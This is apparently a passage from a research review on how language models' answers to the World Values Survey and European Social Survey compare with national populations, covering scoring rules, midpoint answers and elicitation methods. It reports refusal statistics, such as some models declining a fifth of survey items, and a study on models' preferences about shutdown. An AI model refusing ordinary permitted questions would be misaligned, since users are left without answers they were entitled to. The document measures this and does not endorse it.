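| Theme | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o above guessing | Average of 14 models above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
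| Religion | 40.8% | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Family and gender roles | 39.1% | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Social inequality | 36.6% | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| Role of government | 39.9% | 16.2 | 12.8 |
| Work | 38.9% | 16.0 | 13.4 |

Contrary to the usual claim, models did best on religion. The two most economic themes, inequality and work, were about as difficult as family and gender roles. GPT-4o did slightly better on family and gender roles than on inequality or work, while the average model did slightly worse. Some weaker models had particular trouble with family and gender roles. Mistral-7B, for example, scored only 6.6 points above guessing on that theme, compared with 12.5 on work.

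The models may have done best on religion largely because the profiles included the respondent's religious affiliation, which strongly predicts answers about God or the churches. A respondent's income and occupation help predict views on inequality, but probably less well. The result therefore does not show that the models would do best on religion if the prompt gave only a country.

Wang and colleagues also compared continents on two of the themes, religion and social inequality. On both, the accuracy of every model they examined differed significantly across continents, and the models were generally less accurate for Africans than for Europeans, North Americans and people in Oceania. This is some of the most direct evidence suggesting that the gap on economic questions varies by continent. However, the researchers did not determine which theme varied more after accounting for how much the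 continents disagree on each.

### Economic questions with a country named

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, found a much wider difference between religion and economics. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, how someone from a given country would answer WVS questions, using six wordings of the prompt. For each country and subject, they then combined the 60 sets of answers into a single consensus:

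consensus answer = sum of (respondent's weight × respondent's answer) / sum of the weights

Each "respondent" is one model with one wording, and it counts for more when its answers fit the pattern the others share. The researchers calculated a consensus for each country's people in the same way. They then rounded the models' and the people's consensus answers to the nearest option and counted how often the two matched. Five of the countries, including Malaysia and the United States, are ethnically diverse, and five, including Japan and Germany, are not.

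| Subject | Match in diverse countries | Match in less diverse countries |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% |
| Social values | 61% | 63% |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% |
| Ethical values | 34% | 50% |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% |

Economics has the lowest or nearly the lowest match in both groups of countries, but subjects with longer answer scales also tend to rank lower. The questions on science, ethics and economics mostly have ten options, so a prediction that is one point off usually counts as a miss. The corruption questions have only four, so a rough estimate of a country's views can still round to the right answer.

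The economics figures also rest on small counts. They are consistent with five questions in each country, which would mean 7 matches out of 25 in the diverse countries and 8 out of 25 in the others. A difference of one match is almost no evidence of skew. The models' agreement with one another is more informative. They agreed about economics more than people did, but the answer they tended to converge on usually differed from the population's.

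Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming a country helped GPT-5.4 more on economic fairness than on most other subjects, which suggests that models have useful information about economic attitudes. Economics may look better in their results because their measure gives credit for near misses.

In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o 94 WVS questions in 21 languages, each paired with one country, and told it to answer as a citizen of that country. The number of websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in the error rate. On most subjects, GPT-4o's error rates in languages with few websites, such as Hausa, Amharic and Burmese, were about the same as in the other languages, but they were higher on security, ethical values and political culture.

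Economic values therefore show little difference between the two groups of languages, as the usual claim predicts. However, religious values and social values, which include gender roles, also show little difference. Only the ethical questions, which include items on sexual morality, show the larger difference that the claim predicts for all three of these subjects.

Kazemi and colleagues' definition of an error may have produced some of this pattern. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the country's average by at least half that average. If a country averages 2 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, a model that answers 3 is wrong, but a model that answers 8 on income equality is right if the country averages 6, even though it is twice as far off. Populations that strongly condemn an act have averages near the bottom of the scale, where this rule is strictest. Several of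 the languages with few websites are spoken in such countries, including Nigeria, so the rule could make the ethical gap look more uneven than it is.

An older and narrower study, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024), shows how the choice of questions can affect the result. It compared Egypt with the United States, using GPT-3.5 and three smaller models. The study matched 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, education, social class and marital status, then had the models answer 30 WVS questions as each person. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, the models averaged 59 out of 100 for the Americans and 47 for the Egyptians.

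The 30 questions cover seven themes, none of them economic. Worry about losing a job comes under security, and confidence in banks, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund comes under social capital. Religion has only two questions. The researchers report that models did worse on culturally sensitive topics such as social values, but their design gives no economic result for comparison. The survey's headings also don't reliably show what the questions are about. Under social values, the full WVS questionnaire includes statements that work is a duty to society and that people who don't work turn lazy, alongside statements on gender roles.

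AlKhamissi and colleagues made Egypt and the United States look more different by leaving out every question on which a matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer. With English prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 19 points higher for the Americans. With those questions included, the difference fell to 13 points. This matters for any comparison of subjects because, if Egyptians and Americans agree more often about one subject than another, leaving out shared answers removes more of the evidence that the model treats the two countries alike on that subject.

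None of these studies finds that models are consistently closer to people on economics. Most tested models' predictions about a named country or person, so they don't show whether the economic opinions a model gives when no country is named are about equally far from every population's.

### Knowledge questions

Factual questions need separate treatment because they have correct answers. The WVS has three, all about international organisations. One is the question about permanent seats on the UN Security Council. *World Values Survey Part 5*, an online set of tables, lists the other two, which are about where the IMF has its headquarters and which problems Amnesty International deals with. The interviewer introduces the questions by saying that many people don't know the answers.

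A current model will usually know all three, so its gap with a country depends mainly on how many people there know them too. Suppose that 70% of people in one country and 40% in another choose the right answer to a three-option question, and the rest in each country divide evenly between the wrong ones. A model that is always right would have a divergence of 0.17 from the first country and 0.40 from the second. By the definitions used for values, this difference is a sizeable cultural skew, but the model is closer to the first country only in its knowledge of the United Nations, not in its values.

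Models may well agree with one another, and with experts in any country, on factual questions, but the claim that these questions have smaller gaps confuses that agreement with resemblance to the general public. To imitate a population, a model would have to get some answers wrong and choose each wrong answer about as often as people do. A developer would hardly want that from a chatbot that answers in its own voice.

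Kazemi and colleagues left out the knowledge questions because the answers depend on personal experience and have less to do with a country's values. Other researchers could count them as values by accident if they score the World Values Survey's whole section on social capital and trust. The knowledge questions are in that section, just after a question about whether international organisations should be effective or democratic.

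How a study treats "don't know" answers also affects the result. In the World Values Survey files, all 1,200 respondents in Egypt and all 1,528 in Germany have a valid code on the Security Council question, but the codes run from −2 to 3, where −1 means "don't know" and −2 means no answer. If 40% of a country's people are right, 30% are wrong and 30% don't know, removing the last group raises the share of right answers to 57%, which makes the public look better informed than it is and closer to the model.

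Some other WVS questions concern facts about respondents' own lives, such as how often their family went without enough food or medicine in the past year. A model can only predict the answers to these. Pothugunta and Lalor included five such questions. The models' consensus matched the people's 44% of the time in the diverse countries and 36% in the less diverse ones, compared with 25% for a random guess. Each question had only four options, so long scales cannot explain these low scores. In the less diverse countries, people's answers followed a common pattern much more closely than the models' answers did.

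## Refusals and midpoint answers on the European Social Survey

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), Wightman, Bied and De Bie put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models and recorded how often each gave no usable answer. The rate ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet these two models matched Europeans best on average and had the smallest differences between countries. Both also tended to answer near the middle of the scale, so some of their apparent success may come from not taking positions.

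### Scoring ten models against 50,116 people

The human answers come from the survey's eleventh round, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers used all 47 questions about values or opinions that were not specific to one country. Of these, 21 form a short version of the Portrait Value Questionnaire, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each of the 21 describes an imaginary person, such as someone who wants to be rich or who is loyal to friends, and asks respondents how much that person is like them.

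The other 26 questions are spread unevenly across the domains in the usual claim. Eight are about gender equality, partly because the European Social Survey added a special module on gender to this round. Six are about climate change, five about trust, and three about gay men and lesbians. One is about obedience and respect for authority, and one is about economic policy, asking whether the government should reduce income differences. The last two ask about European unification and where respondents place themselves between left and right. None asks about God, so religion appears mainly as a trait of the respondents.

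The researchers asked each model each question 20 times, in English, without indicating a country. They described the two ends of the scale in words and asked for a whole number, but did not forbid refusals. They extracted the answers with fixed rules, which matched the researchers' hand coding on 97.6% of 127 longer replies. They counted a model's most common answer as its answer to the question. Two of the ten "models" are Mistral Medium 3.5 at two settings for how much it reasons before replying.

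For one respondent and one question, the score is

score = 1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / R

where R is the size of the scale. Wightman and colleagues averaged this over the questions for each respondent and then over the respondents in each country. The paper defines R as the number of options in one place and as the range of the scale in another. The choice matters a little. Opposite ends of a five-point scale score 0.2 if R is 5 and 0 if R is 4. The examples below use the range.

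This score compares a model with individual people rather than with their country's mean, so a model that exactly matches the mean of a divided country can still score poorly.

Using only each model's most common answer also hides some uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 76.9% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on 15.1%. When the researchers resampled the replies, DeepSeek V4's most common answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 questions. The overall scores changed noticeably, but the differences between countries and social groups stayed much the same.

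### Which models refused, and what they refused

Three of the climate questions came in three wordings each, so there were 53 items in total. On eight of these, at least one model gave no usable answer in 20 attempts. Wightman and colleagues left those eight out of their main analysis for every model. The table shows the percentage of missing answers on all 53 items and on the remaining 45. The figures for the eight dropped items can be calculated from the other two columns.

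| Model | All items | 45 shared items | 8 dropped items | Items never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 58 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 11.8 | 71 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5 | 7.4 | 88 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
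| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2 | 11.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5 | 8.9 | 13 | 0 |

The paper counts every missing answer as a refusal, including replies from which its rules could not extract a number. The GPT and Claude models' missing answers are concentrated in a few subjects. Mistral Medium 3.5 gave no usable answer about one time in ten on both sets, which suggests that its failures had little to do with the topic.

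Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone accounts for seven of the eight dropped items. If the researchers had tested only DeepSeek and Mistral models, they would have kept all 53 items. The choice of models can therefore determine which subjects a study covers.

The eight dropped items include four of the questions with the most missing human answers, among them the two that people most often skipped. 14.9% of respondents did not place themselves on the left-right scale, and 13.2% did not say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Wightman and colleagues describe most of the eight as controversial or as concerning specific institutions. The list of questions includes trust in the European Parliament and in the United Nations. Respondents skipped few questions overall, with a median of all 47 answered and an average of 45.4.

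People and models may skip the same questions for different reasons. *Socialised to think in terms of left and right?*, a study of seven earlier rounds of the survey, found that on average 13% of respondents could not place themselves on the left-right scale, with 2% in Norway and 31% in Lithuania. People placed themselves less often in countries with a less polarised political elite or a recent authoritarian past. Any current model can explain what left and right mean, so it is unlikely to refuse because the terms are unfamiliar.

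Missing answers from survey respondents also affect measurements of cultural skew. A researcher who leaves out everyone who skipped the left-right question compares the model's answer with those of nearly all Norwegians but only about two-thirds of Lithuanians. The excluded Lithuanians may well differ from those who answered, for instance in how closely they follow politics.

Leaving out the refused questions does not, on average, hide the largest gaps. All five model versions that answered every item scored higher on the full set than on the shared one. DeepSeek V4, for example, scored 0.632 and 0.608 respectively. If the questions count equally, it must have scored at least about 0.75 on the dropped items, well above its score on the others. The same calculation gives similar results for the other four. This result covers only the average gap, so a model could be close to most Europeans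 on these questions and still be much closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians.

### How refusal changes with the task

A model that often refuses survey questions may rarely refuse other political requests. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined texts that models wrote about issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude refused 0.9% of those requests, GPT 0.2%, Mistral 0.1% and DeepSeek 2.9%. DeepSeek had the highest refusal rate, although it seldom refused the survey questions. Claude may have refused much less often than on the survey because a model can draft an argument without giving its own opinion.

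*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 took a position in over 90% of its answers to direct political questions, while other systems did so less often. The study counted a reply as a refusal when the system declined to give a view of its own. On climate change, models commonly stated the scientific consensus as fact, and the study put these replies in a separate category.

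Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied the question format while keeping the models and subjects fixed. A prompt that asked models to put an exchange rate on two outcomes produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for one that described increasing costs in words. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of all requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none. The questions were about what models prefer for themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown, so these rates do not carry over to values surveys.

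Hung also separated refusals from other failures. Besides the refusals, 14.7% of Claude's replies were malformed and 3.6% were deflections or hedges. Claude's coverage was 63.3%, but that figure alone does not show why the rest was missing. Another model, Hermes, had lower coverage, at 37.1%, but refused only 1.3% of the time. More than half of its replies were malformed, and many hit the length limit.

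Even genuine refusals can have different reasons. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a survey question because the prompt had told it to be an accountant who helps clients evade taxes, but it answered all 18 questions under three other identities. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected to the survey itself, replying that it lacked grounds to take firm positions on deeply contested questions. The first refusal had little to do with the survey's topic, while the second could easily recur on religion or abortion. The language of the prompt can also matter, as it did for Gemini in the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, but Wightman and colleagues used only English.

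### Three ways to treat a missing answer

Researchers can drop a refused question, code the refusal as a midpoint answer, or treat it as a separate answer. This choice can affect the measured gap between a model and a national population.

Suppose a survey has three questions, on economic policy, homosexuality and the importance of God, each answered on a scale from 0 to 1. Country A averages 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and country B averages 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. A model that answers 0.5, 0.95 and 0.2 has an average gap of 0.017 with A and 0.55 with B, so it is 0.533 closer to A. Now suppose the model refuses to answer the last two questions.

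| Treatment | Gap with A | Gap with B | How much closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 0.017 | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Drop the refused questions | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Code refusals as 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.300 | 0.067 |
| Score refusals as the largest possible gap | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.033 |

Dropping the questions the model refused leaves only economic policy, so the model looks close to both countries. Coding the refusals as midpoints assigns the model moderate answers it never gave about God and homosexuality. The model then appears moderately far from both countries, even though the two countries disagree sharply on these topics.

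The last row treats a refusal as an answer that almost nobody in either country gave, so the model looks far from both countries, by nearly the same amount. All three treatments remove most of the skew in this example. A researcher whose model refuses cannot tell how much skew the treatment removed, because the figures in the first row do not exist for that model. In a real survey, the treatments would remove less of the skew if the refused questions divided countries less.

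Wightman and colleagues dropped the eight items for all ten models, which keeps the comparison between models fair but also discards Mistral Large's answers, even though it almost always gave one. The rule also kept items for which a model gave as few as one usable reply out of 20, so a model's "most common" answer could rest on a single reply. In the resampling exercise, the number of items that every model answered fell as low as 41, which suggests that a few of the kept items had very few usable replies.

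*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) removes "don't know" answers and refusals from the human data one question at a time, which keeps a respondent's other answers. It then rescales the remaining shares to add up to 100%. This gives people and models the same list of options, but it assumes that people who said "don't know" or refused would have split like everyone else.

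Hung's main statistical method needed a score in every cell, so he dropped Claude, Hermes and Llama, which had incomplete data, and kept the other five of the eight models. The main result therefore excludes the model that refused most.

Coding refusals as midpoint answers is the riskiest choice for a study of cultural skew, because the resulting data look complete. Nguyen and Ahmad had good reason to reject the position on the cultural map that this coding gave AceGPT.

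A better approach is to model refusals and opinions separately. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, did this for 105 statements about American politics. They let models reply freely and had another model sort the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They then estimated the chance of avoidance on each statement with a standard formula from educational testing:

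chance of avoidance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the model's general tendency to avoid such statements, b is the level of t at which the model is as likely to avoid the statement as to answer it, and a is how sharply the statement separates avoidant models from others. A second calculation estimated the political lean of the remaining answers.

The models were small or old, but the result shows what a single average can hide. GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its replies, so any estimate of its politics would have rested on about one reply in 13. The rate fell to 0.42% after further training on liberal text and to 1.66% after further training on conservative text. The statement that best separated avoidant models from others was about economic growth and equality, so avoidance is not necessarily limited to religion and sex.

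### Why middle answers score well

A midpoint answer counts towards coverage even if it expresses no view, and it is also a safe guess. Suppose people in a country divide evenly among the five options of an agreement scale. A model that always answers 3 scores 0.70, one that picks options at random scores 0.60, and one that always answers 5 scores 0.50. Answers of 3 and 5 each match a fifth of the population exactly, but 3 is never more than two steps from anyone's answer.

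Wightman and colleagues point out that even random answers favour people near the middle. On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, let d be the distance between a respondent's answer and the midpoint. Then

expected score for random answers = 0.75 − d²

score for always answering the midpoint = 1 − d

Both scores fall as people's answers become more extreme, regardless of direction. A model that gives midpoint answers therefore scores the same against two countries with opposite and equally extreme views, even though it agrees with neither.

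The actual scores partly fit this pattern. The next table shows each model's average score on the shared items and its spread across countries, measured as the standard deviation of the 30 national averages.

| Model | Average score | Spread across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.0205 |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.0168 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.0315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.0261 |
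| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 0.0234 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 0.0231 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 0.0247 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 0.584 | 0.0295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.0249 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 0.581 | 0.0296 |

Wightman and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer at the midpoint. These models have the two highest average scores and the two smallest spreads, which would be expected if midpoint answers were raising their scores. Jian and colleagues' index of skew divides the spread by the average, so the models' small spreads and high averages would both lower their skew.

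In their appendix, the researchers checked how far such effects could explain their results. They compared each respondent's extremeness, the average distance of that person's answers from the midpoint, with how well the respondent matched each model. For two models, people with more extreme answers had clearly lower match scores. One was Mistral Large, and the other is given as Claude Opus 4.6 in the appendix but Claude Opus 4.7 in the main text.

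The country figures fit the main text better. Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest spread of the ten models, which would be odd if it mostly avoided taking sides. Still, a low score among people with extreme answers is only indirect evidence that a model gives middle answers, and the two Claude models may have this tendency to different degrees.

In the appendix, Wightman and colleagues also score an imaginary model that always gives the exact midpoint. Because its answers reflect no opinions, any difference between groups in its scores must come from how strongly people answer. Its scores did differ between social groups, but not in the same pattern as the real models' scores. They conclude that extreme answering does not explain their core findings, though it may contribute for some groups, especially with the two models that tend to give midpoint answers.

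That conclusion is reasonable for the ranking of groups, which was similar across models, but it does not settle whether Claude Opus 4.7 is more even-handed than Claude Opus 4.6 or just less committal. The imaginary model is also an imperfect comparison for real models, because the 21 questions about personal values use a six-point scale. It answers them with the midpoint, 3.5, which no respondent or real model could choose.

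Similar doubts apply to people's middle answers. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports a 2008 survey in Britain that asked about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers asked everyone who had chosen "neither/nor" whether they had an opinion in the middle or no real opinion. The vast majority said they had no real opinion. People who claimed more interest in the subject were more likely to hide a "don't know" this way, which contradicts the idea that people choose the middle out of laziness.

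The subjects in that survey were obscure, so the share would probably be lower for gay rights or gender equality. But where people do choose the midpoint to save face, a model that also answers 3 is scored as matching them exactly. The model's prompt described only the two ends of the scale and left out the words "neither agree nor disagree", so a 3 from the model and a 3 from a respondent may mean very different things. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving models an explicit way not to answer, because a neutral option does not serve the same purpose.

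Looking at several answers together can help distinguish a moderate view from an evasion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) tested whether models' answers to different World Values Survey questions are related to each other as people's are. Models whose answers matched people's closely on average did not always show these relationships. A model that answered everything from the middle would fail such a test, because its answers to one question would not help predict its answers to another. The prompting method also affected the results, as models answered differently when they reasoned step by step.

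### How much a respondent's country explains

The ten models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with an average difference of 0.0896 between the two, or a little over a third of a step on a five-point scale. The models generally matched Scandinavian and central European countries well and some Balkan and Baltic countries badly. The difference between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than any difference between social groups, including those defined by income, education and religion.

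Countries differ in their mix of ages, incomes, occupations and other traits, so the researchers gave more weight to respondents who were unusual for their country but typical of the whole sample. This barely changed the spread, which fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between countries in the traits the survey measured therefore explain little of the skew.

Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict how well each individual would match each model. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. A set of 15 social traits explained about as much or slightly less, and country and those traits together explained between 27.8% and 42.8%.

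Mistral Large's low figure is ambiguous in the same way as its small spread. Its answers may match those of Swedes and Bulgarians equally well, or they may be so close to the midpoint that they match neither group's well.

On just the 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained much more than social traits did. These questions ask whether it is important to be successful, help others or follow rules, and do not mention laws or public disputes. Some psychologists have long argued that such values differ far more within countries than between them. If so, even a model with strong opinions would show little skew on these questions.

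Wightman and colleagues suggest that broader questions may capture a country's political climate and media as well as its people's values. For example, two people can both value equality but disagree about adoption by same-sex couples. This supports the idea that skew depends on the subject, but it does not show that sexuality and gender are responsible, because the broader set also covers trust, climate change and the European Union. The two sets also differ in format, and a question about whether an imaginary person is "like you" may be odd for a chatbot.

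### Muslims, Orthodox Christians and Protestants

Among the social traits, religious denomination produced the widest differences in how well people matched the models. Muslims had the lowest match of any social group, 0.035 below the average and 0.051 below Protestants. Eastern Orthodox Christians also had a low match. Catholics matched the models less well than Protestants did, and religious people less well than non-religious people.

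None of the questions mentions God, so these differences must come from questions on other subjects. Wightman and colleagues think traditional views on gender and homosexuality may explain them. Most of the models either refused questions on these topics or answered in favour of equality and equal rights. The same questions might explain why women matched the models slightly better than men did, by 0.0095.

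Questions about gender and gay rights could account for the whole gap between Protestants and Muslims. At most ten of the roughly 40 shared questions are on these subjects, because the one on harassment claims was among those dropped. If all ten remained and they alone produced the gap, the difference would have to average about 0.2 per question, or four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale. That is large, but plausible on subjects such as adoption by same-sex couples.

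The researchers did not publish the scores question by question, so the explanation remains untested. Denomination also overlaps with country. Orthodox Christians in the sample live largely in countries such as Greece, Serbia and Bulgaria, while many Protestants live in Scandinavia, and the reweighting did not fully balance denomination between countries. Recalculating the scores without the gender and gay-rights questions would show how much of the difference they cause. The result would still cover only the questions that all ten models answered, and those that some models refused may divide believers from non-believers more sharply.

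## What changes when models are made to choose

Some researchers try to prevent refusals and midpoint answers by giving a model only two options. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, did this by turning the ten items of the cultural map into everyday dilemmas. The three small models they tested were still closer to Denmark than to India, Mexico or Vietnam, so refusals alone do not explain the Western lean. But other studies show that how researchers get an answer can change which country a model seems to resemble.

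### Survey questions as dilemmas

Dang and colleagues first asked the survey questions directly. Llama 3.2-3B refused to answer 10% of the time when the prompt gave it a persona with a nationality, and 30% when the prompt also described the persona's values. Qwen3-4B chose a rating of 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40% of its answers.

One example adapts the question of how important religion is in a person's life. In the rewritten version, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support the plan (option A) or oppose it (option B). Supporting the plan looks like the secular choice, but a member of a religious minority might also want elective holidays, and an unbeliever might want to keep Christmas.

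Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600, set in families, workplaces and legal disputes. The model does not write a reply. The researchers read the raw scores that it gives the letters A and B as the next piece of text, and convert them into a preference:

preference = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here s₁ is the score for the letter of the secular or self-expressive option, and s₂ is the score for the other letter. If the model gives the first of these letters twice the probability of the second, the preference is 0.67. Models often favour the letter A whatever it stands for, so the researchers assigned the letters at random. They then averaged the preferences and rescaled them to the original survey scale, so 0.67 becomes 7 on a ten-point question.

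This conversion treats the likelihood of a choice as the strength of an opinion. Someone who rates homosexuality at 6 out of 10 might side with a gay relative in every dilemma, but a model that did so with certainty would score 10.

All three models appeared more secular and self-expressive on the dilemmas than on the direct questions. The dilemmas may have revealed values that did not show in the direct answers, or they may have made the secular and self-expressive options more attractive. The human data cannot be used to tell which, because the countries' positions come from people's answers to the original questions. The table shows each model's distance from four countries on the cultural map when the prompt named no country.

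| Model | Denmark | Vietnam | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.71 | 1.80 | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.59 | 3.81 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2.14 | 3.05 | 3.66 | 3.90 |

Telling a model that it was born and lived in one of these countries brought it significantly closer in only one of the 12 combinations.

### Where dilemmas and direct answers agree

To check that the dilemmas measure what the survey measures, Dang and colleagues had 65 people in Vietnam answer the ten survey items and three dilemmas for each item. The table shows the correlation between people's direct answers and their choices in the dilemmas.

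| Item | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 |
| Children's qualities | 0.41 |
| Happiness | 0.20 |
| Petitions | 0.13 |
| National pride | 0.12 |
| Abortion | 0.07 |
| National aims | −0.11 |
| Trust | −0.30 |

The match is best on God, authority and homosexuality, which are among the subjects that models avoid most often and on which the usual claim predicts large gaps. It is poor on most other subjects. The researchers count six items as validated, but these include trust, where the correlation is statistically significant in the wrong direction, and abortion, which passed a separate test based on individual choices despite a correlation near zero.

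Some of the dilemmas address a different subject from the survey questions on the same topic. The survey asks how happy people are, while the dilemmas on happiness present a choice between happiness and duty. The dilemmas on national aims are about personal life choices.

The check also covers only human respondents in one country. A person's choice about holidays may follow from their belief in God, but a model could have learned the two answers from unrelated texts.

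People can also respond differently to a direct question than to a scenario. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as unimportant but supported it more strongly when a scenario described it. The researchers think the term was unfamiliar. Direct questions can therefore understate a population's support for a value, as well as a model's.

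### From a reply to a number

Most researchers keep the survey questions as they are and get answers in one of several ways. They can let the model reply freely and have a person or another model classify the text. They can tell it to give only a number, or use software that blocks every output except the valid options. They can also skip the reply and read the probabilities of the possible first tokens, the small pieces of text from which a model builds its reply.

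With the last method, researchers often rescale the probabilities so that the valid options add up to 100%. Suppose a model has a 90% probability of starting a refusal, 8% of answering "yes" and 2% of answering "no". Rescaling divides 8 and 2 by their sum, 10, which gives 80% "yes" and 20% "no".

| Model | Refuses | Yes | No | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refuses | 90% | 8% | 2% | 80% yes, 20% no |
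| Always answers | 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% yes, 20% no |

After rescaling, both models would perfectly match a country where 80% of people say yes, although a user who asked the first model would usually get no valid answer. Reporting how much probability each model puts on valid options, here 10% and 100%, would show the difference. Dang and colleagues' formula rescales in the same way because it uses only the scores for A and B, and they do not report how much probability fell outside those two options. Jian and colleagues' comparison of 59 countries also used first-token scoring.

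*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's most probable first token differs from its written answer. It put 414 American opinion questions to six models, all now old. For Llama 2-7B, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases, partly because about half of the model's written replies were refusals. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figure fell to 13.3%. Stricter instructions generally reduced the mismatch, but after an example that ended in "Answer: C", the larger model favoured C as its first token about 85% of the time.

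Ten-point scales also cause a problem for models that write numbers one digit at a time, because a first token of "1" could be the start of 1 or 10, the two ends of the scale.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using eight methods to simulate American and German respondents with ten open-weight models. It also varied the order of the options and whether they had letters, and measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with plain first-token scoring and 0.53 when only valid options could appear. It rose to 0.74 when the model had to write a valid option, and to 0.76 when it replied freely and then classified its own reply. Forcing the model to write a valid option also gave some of the closest matches to real respondents. That is a good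 reason to use this method to simulate people, but it does not show what a model would answer when it is not simulating someone.

No method of getting models to answer the World Values Survey is clearly best. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared several on 206 of the survey's questions. According to a summary in *GYROval* (2026), the answers from every method changed with how the options were presented, and the most robust method scored the probability of each whole answer instead of its first token. *GYROval* also cites conflicting evidence on forced choice. In one study, models' choices became close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural differences grew stronger without fixed options.

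### One questionnaire, four procedures

Even when a model writes its answers, small changes in procedure can affect the results more than the choice of country. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. The results cover the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China, although the abstract mentions five countries.

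The study varied whether the model gave only a number or first explained its reasoning step by step. It also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, with sampling, in which it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The table shows the average squared difference between Mistral-7B's answers in English and each country's mean answers, on scales from 0 to 1.

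| Procedure | United States | Germany | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only, greedy | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| Number only, sampled | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.056 |
| Step by step, greedy | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| Step by step, sampled | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

On the same measure, the United States differs from Britain by 0.009 and from Iran by 0.046. When Mistral reasons step by step and its answers are sampled, it is about as close to the Americans as some Western countries are to one another. If greedy decoding replaces sampling, Mistral is more than eight times as far from the Americans, and the country closest to it is China. A researcher who tried only one procedure could therefore report a Western lean or the opposite, depending on the procedure.

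EuroLLM's nearest country also changed, as Mistral's did. When EuroLLM, which its developers trained for European languages, answered step by step in English, it was closest to the United States and Britain with greedy decoding but closest to Iran with sampling.

Part of the improvement from sampling probably comes from averaging, since the average of many varied answers tends to be nearer the middle of the scale, where most countries' averages are. A greedy run also gives one fixed set of answers, and because the model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, an odd early answer could affect later ones. The study recommends step-by-step reasoning with at least 100 samples. It gives no results by topic, so it is unclear whether answers about religion are more or less sensitive to the procedure than answers about economics.

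### Claude's answers beyond every surveyed country

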